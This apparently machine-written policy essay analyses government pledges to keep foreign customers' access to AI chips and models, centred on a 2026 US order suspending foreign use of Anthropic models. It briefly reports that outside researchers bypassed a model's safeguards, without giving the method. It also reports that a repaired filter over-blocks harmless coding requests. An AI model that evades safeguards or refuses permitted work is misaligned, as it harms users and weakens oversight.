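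Suppliers have a serious argument against such pledges. A large group of chips can train a powerful model within months, and once someone has copied the weights, nobody can reliably get them back. If a supplier had promised a year's notice before imposing controls, a customer caught training a model for an army could finish before they took effect. Military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart by watching a chip, because both involve the same kinds of calculation. BIS avoided that problem by looking at where the customer has its headquarters, which is easier to check but also restricts Chinese companies with no military work.

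The two sides could agree more easily if they treated the powers separately. For new chips, the supplier's government might promise only to give six months' notice before tightening its licensing, with an exception for customers who divert chips. For chips already delivered to a named data centre, it could promise not to disable them or block updates and repairs unless the chips moved or a barred company used them. An inspector can check both conditions from location records and customer accounts.

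If the supplying government suspected a violation, it could suspend service to the data centre at once, but would have to restore it within 30 days unless an inspector confirmed the violation. The buyer would have to open its records to the inspector, and some governments will not let foreigners see who uses their computers. The supplying government could also promise to pay for the lost computing time if the inspector found no violation, which would make officials think harder before acting on a weak suspicion.

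## Pledges not to cut off access to AI models

Model access means using an AI model over a network while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the developer. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the customer sends a question and receives only the answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A customer that loses access therefore has nothing left to run, whereas a company that owns AI chips can keep running them after the supplier's government blocks further sales.

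A customer of an AI model has no reserve to use during a dispute. A bank that uses an American model to check its software, for example, loses the service as soon as the developer turns it off. The developer can also turn it off for everyone at once, whereas a government stops chip shipments one at a time.

The government can forbid the service, and the developer can withdraw it because it costs too much, it seems unsafe, or an official asked. A government's pledge binds only the government, so the customer also needs a promise from the developer. Trade law offers little protection, since WTO rules on services mainly govern how a country treats foreign suppliers, not whether it lets its own companies serve customers abroad.

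### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Within days the government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

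The letter required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American customers. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced.

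Some of the harm fell on American companies. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, had developers in Canada who lost access at once. It sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter. It let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations in Anthropic's security programme still had to wait for Mythos 5 while the company discussed wider access with the government,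 according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Customers also got back a slightly different product, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. A pledge not to "cut off" access would not cover such a change, and probably should not, because a developer has to be able to repair its safeguards. If a beneficiary fears that a government might order a much weaker version for foreigners, it could ask for the same version that American customers receive.

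The government gained further cooperation from Anthropic as well as a repaired safeguard. Lutnick's second letter mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, and by 30 June Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Some of this continued older cooperation. But in October Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A government that values export controls as a bargaining tool has a reason to use them even when the danger is small, and doing so also harms foreign customers, who have no say in the dispute.

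### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately, without consulting the public, that the company now needs a licence. The department cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

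The regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including American allies. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Four members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the department had carried out the public notice and the consultation between agencies that the Act requires before officials name an emerging technology.

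A larger doubt is whether using a model over a network counts as an export at all. The export rules cover sending technology abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable 5 users see neither the weights nor the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In 2016 it added that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The June letter was written as if BIS already had that authority.

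The government also has a case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to govern. Access can also give away some of the technology. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

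*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's authority plausible and suggests a narrower theory, under which an answer that helps someone build a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack, might itself count as controlled technology. This theory would justify a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, unless the developer's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

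The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the company no longer needed a court to cancel it, and the legal question stayed open. A pledge not to use the military intelligence regulation would therefore be nearly worthless, because officials could issue the same order on another ground. When the source of a power is this uncertain, the pledge should describe the result it rules out, which is that customers in the partner country lose the service because of a government action.

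### India's assurance

On 24 June, while both models were still off, S. Krishnan, the head of India's IT ministry, met Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, in Washington. Krishnan then told reporters that the Americans had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I think that was an assurance." According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, he also said that India would have to wait and see what happened in practice.

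Helberg did not repeat the promise in public. He called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions" and said that both governments meant to continue "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely. These remarks are about how partners will get access, but India wanted to know whether it could lose access later.

It is unclear what the assurance rules out. Seth understood it to protect access to future models, while Hindustan Times took it to mean that trusted partners would keep the access they already had. Indian users of Fable 5 had been without it for twelve days when the two officials met, so either the assurance had an unstated exception or it applied only from then on. The assurance also doesn't stop Washington from withholding a new model from the start. On 26 June, OpenAI released its newest model only to a short list of partners at the government's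 request, so a country with nobody on the list had no access that could be cut off.

The assurance is also weak in legal form. The public knows of it only through India, its beneficiary, and an under secretary of state's office does not give him the power to bind the United States. Ihlen's promise to Denmark in 1919 was also oral and private, but he was a foreign minister speaking about his own field. Helberg was describing a power that his department did not hold, because export controls belong to the Commerce Department. A tribunal would probably find no obligation. India could improve its position by writing to the secretary of state with its understanding of the promise and asking him to confirm it. If he declined, India would know not to rely on Krishnan's account.

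Lutnick signed both of the June letters, and he could send a third in an afternoon without asking the State Department. Other departments may also influence these decisions. BIS said its November rule on remote access to chips was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale took this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it. So an assurance from one department is poor evidence of what the others will do.

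India has few ways to penalize a breach. The United States would mainly lose foreign customers' trust in its AI companies, and Rozenshtein thought fear of losing that trust gave the government a reason to settle the June dispute quickly. Krishnan said countries need "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply", according to ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026). If India found them, a cut-off would hurt it less, but the United States would also have less influence to protect by keeping its pledge.

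India had some protection in June because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The ban on foreigners therefore also took the models away from American companies, which wanted them back. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off India alone, and few Americans would notice. Better identity checks would protect customers in other countries from a dispute about one country, but they would make it easier for Washington to break a promise to that country.

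This was the first time the government had used export controls to stop access to a model, and it ended them after 18 days. As of early December, it does not appear to have issued a similar order against a released model, so the assurance is still untested.

### The Pax Silica declaration

Krishnan and Helberg met on the sidelines of a summit of Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure its partners' supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI. India signed the group's declaration in February 2026, and nine more signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined on the day of the meeting. A firm promise on model access in the declaration would therefore have protected many of the governments that the June order had alarmed.

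There is no sign that the Pax Silica declaration contains a pledge not to cut off access to AI models. Krishnan did not cite the declaration as the source of the assurance, and officials cited in the news agency report that ETV Bharat carried described Pax Silica as a pact for economic and military security rather than a trade agreement. No later public document appears to have put the assurance in writing. At the summit's opening, Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, said that future technologies were too important to be "left vulnerable to coercive policies and markets". He was alluding to China, but a partner that lost access to an American model could embarrass American officials by quoting him. The remark would not give the partner a legal claim.

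American allies had reason to want more assurance that they would keep their access to AI models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models made allies less able to defend their computer systems. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

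Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute unless American authorities had reviewed them first. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Bloomberg had already reported that Anthropic did not give the institute the latest version of Mythos, for unexplained reasons.

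On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's spokespeople immediately confirmed this, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

Two earlier agreements cover some of the same subjects. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum that planned for them to develop tests together and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of September 2025, provided for a closer partnership between the British institute and its renamed American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither memorandum appears to promise Britain access to unreleased American models. Britain got that access through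 voluntary arrangements with the developers, so the September request probably broke no promise between the governments, although it fit poorly with the spirit of a partnership.

The administration used no licence, letter or regulation that a court could examine. The companies were presumably free to refuse, but they knew what had happened to Anthropic in June. According to Michael, the government imposed export controls within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw its model. A request from officials who can impose such controls is a substitute for an order, and a pledge that mentions only licences would not cover it. The government would have to promise not to order or ask a developer to withhold a model from the partner.

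The United States had a fair reason for wanting to review models first. An unreleased model may lack its final safeguards, and each additional group of testers increases the risk that dangerous abilities will leak. But British testers may find a flaw that American testers miss, before the public can use the model. The United States could protect most of its interest by promising Britain access within a fixed period, for example ten days from the start of the American review, so that a slow review could not keep Britain out indefinitely.

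### Parts of a stronger pledge

A government could start by publishing a licence exception, a rule stating who may use a controlled model without applying for permission. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control describing the technical features that concern the agency, so that developers know which models are covered. An exception could then cover all customers in India apart from those it names. Morrison Foerster explains that the November chip rule has a similar exemption for American companies, provided the exporter reports the transactions. The rule for models would also have to state that a private letter cannot override it, or officials could repeat what they did in June.

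Approving a whole class of users in advance creates a security risk, because an approved company may have a dishonest employee or an owner with ties to a hostile government. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that a partner with access to Mythos was too closely linked to China. Usage reports would help find such a user, but only after it had used the model.

A notice period would have changed what happened in June more than any other measure. The Commerce Department can choose to give notice. Besides the 90 days for existing data centres, its November chip rule let shipments already on their way on 19 November go ahead if they were completed by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). With 90 days' notice, Legion could have tested another model and rewritten its software before losing Fable 5.

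But a hostile customer could use the same 90 days to run as many attacks as possible, or to collect answers for distillation. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting each customer to its usual volume of use once notice begins, though that would not stop a customer whose ordinary use was already harmful.

A pledge to keep existing systems running would protect customers who cannot switch within a notice period. Suppose an Indian hospital spends a year testing a model that helps doctors read scans. The American government could promise not to interrupt that use for two years, even if it denied the hospital newer models. The developer would have to make a similar promise, because it might otherwise retire the old model to free its computers for a new one. Its contract with the hospital could fix the period and the price.

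This part of the pledge would keep older models running after people have found ways to misuse them. It should therefore let the developer fix the models. It could also cover only the hospital's stated purpose, so that nobody there could use the account to write attack software. But the developer would have to monitor the account to enforce that limit, and a hospital might object to an American company watching how its doctors work.

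A partner that wants protection against both the government and the developer could ask to hold a copy of the weights on its own territory. If the copy runs on computers under Indian control, an order from Washington cannot immediately stop it. A milder version would place an encrypted copy with a neutral holder, who would release the key only if the United States broke its pledge. Either version would need American approval at the start because, according to Rozenshtein, export controls cover the weights more clearly than any other part of a model. The developer would also have to agree, and it might refuse to let its most valuable property leave its servers.

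Holding weights abroad is the most dangerous of these devices, because someone who steals the weights can copy them without limit and can often remove the safeguards by training the model further. The United States could not then withdraw the model from anyone. It could keep some control by requiring both governments to approve each use of the key, but India would then depend on American consent again. The copy would also lose value as newer models appeared, and India would need its own supply of chips to run it. Holding weights abroad makes the most sense for an older model that runs an important service and can do little harm if stolen.

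If the government promised compensation, it could still cut off access but would have to pay for the loss. A fixed daily sum would work better than a promise of damages, because a company would struggle to prove in court what a faster model would have earned it. Legion argued that it could never win back the ground lost during a suspension, so money would only partly replace what it had relied on. The American savings banks' case suggests that the government should put the promise in contracts with customers, since Congress could repeal a statutory right to payment.

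Officials who face a large bill may hesitate in a real emergency. They would hesitate less if the government owed nothing once an independent review confirmed the danger, but officials acting on incomplete evidence could not be sure in advance that the danger was real.

### Dangers found after release

Governments have a serious reason to refuse such pledges. Testers, including some working for the American and British governments, spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but outside researchers found a way around them within days. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats a model's safeguards much more broadly. If the government had promised every foreign customer 90 days' notice, it could not respond to such a discovery in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued earlier in June that the government should have the power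 to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

A narrow emergency exception could meet most of this objection, but the drafter has to decide whether the government may act before the review or only after it. Let *p* be the chance that a reported danger is real, *H* the harm per day if it is real and the model stays on, and *L* the daily loss to users if the model is off. Turning the model off while the review takes place is better if

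*p* × *H* > *L*.

Suppose *H* is $500 million and *L* is $50 million. If officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, leaving the model on has an expected cost of $100 million a day, which is more than *L*, so they should turn it off before the review. If the chance is below 10 per cent, they should wait for the review. If the developer can turn off only the dangerous function, *L* might fall to $5 million, and turning that function off before the review would make sense even if the chance were just over 1 per cent. In either order, a shorter review reduces the cost of being wrong.

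Because an attack on a power grid could make *H* enormous, most governments will insist on acting first. An exception for a pledge to India might read:

> The United States may suspend access to a model if it has evidence of a specific risk of serious harm that became known after release. It shall give its reasons to India and the developer within 24 hours, and shall suspend only the functions or users that create the risk. The suspension ends after 14 days unless a panel of independent experts confirms the risk. The United States shall not use a suspension to obtain any other concession.

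Under this clause the government could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to give India and Anthropic its reasons by the next evening. The actual letter gave no details. Unless the panel supported it, the suspension would have ended on 26 June, only five days before Fable 5 actually returned. Knowing the date in advance would have helped India more than the five days, because its companies could have decided whether to wait or switch suppliers.

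The panel would have had to settle a disagreement. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw could have made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things. Later, according to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws. A panel could use such a scale, but it should not let developers alone decide how serious their own failures are.

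Some evidence may come from spies, and the United States would not show it to an Indian expert. The panel might then have to consist of Americans with security clearance, whom India would have less reason to trust. The two governments could divide the work so that the American members examine the secret evidence and a joint group tests the model. If the joint group could not reproduce the danger and the American members could not explain why, India would have grounds to demand that access resume.
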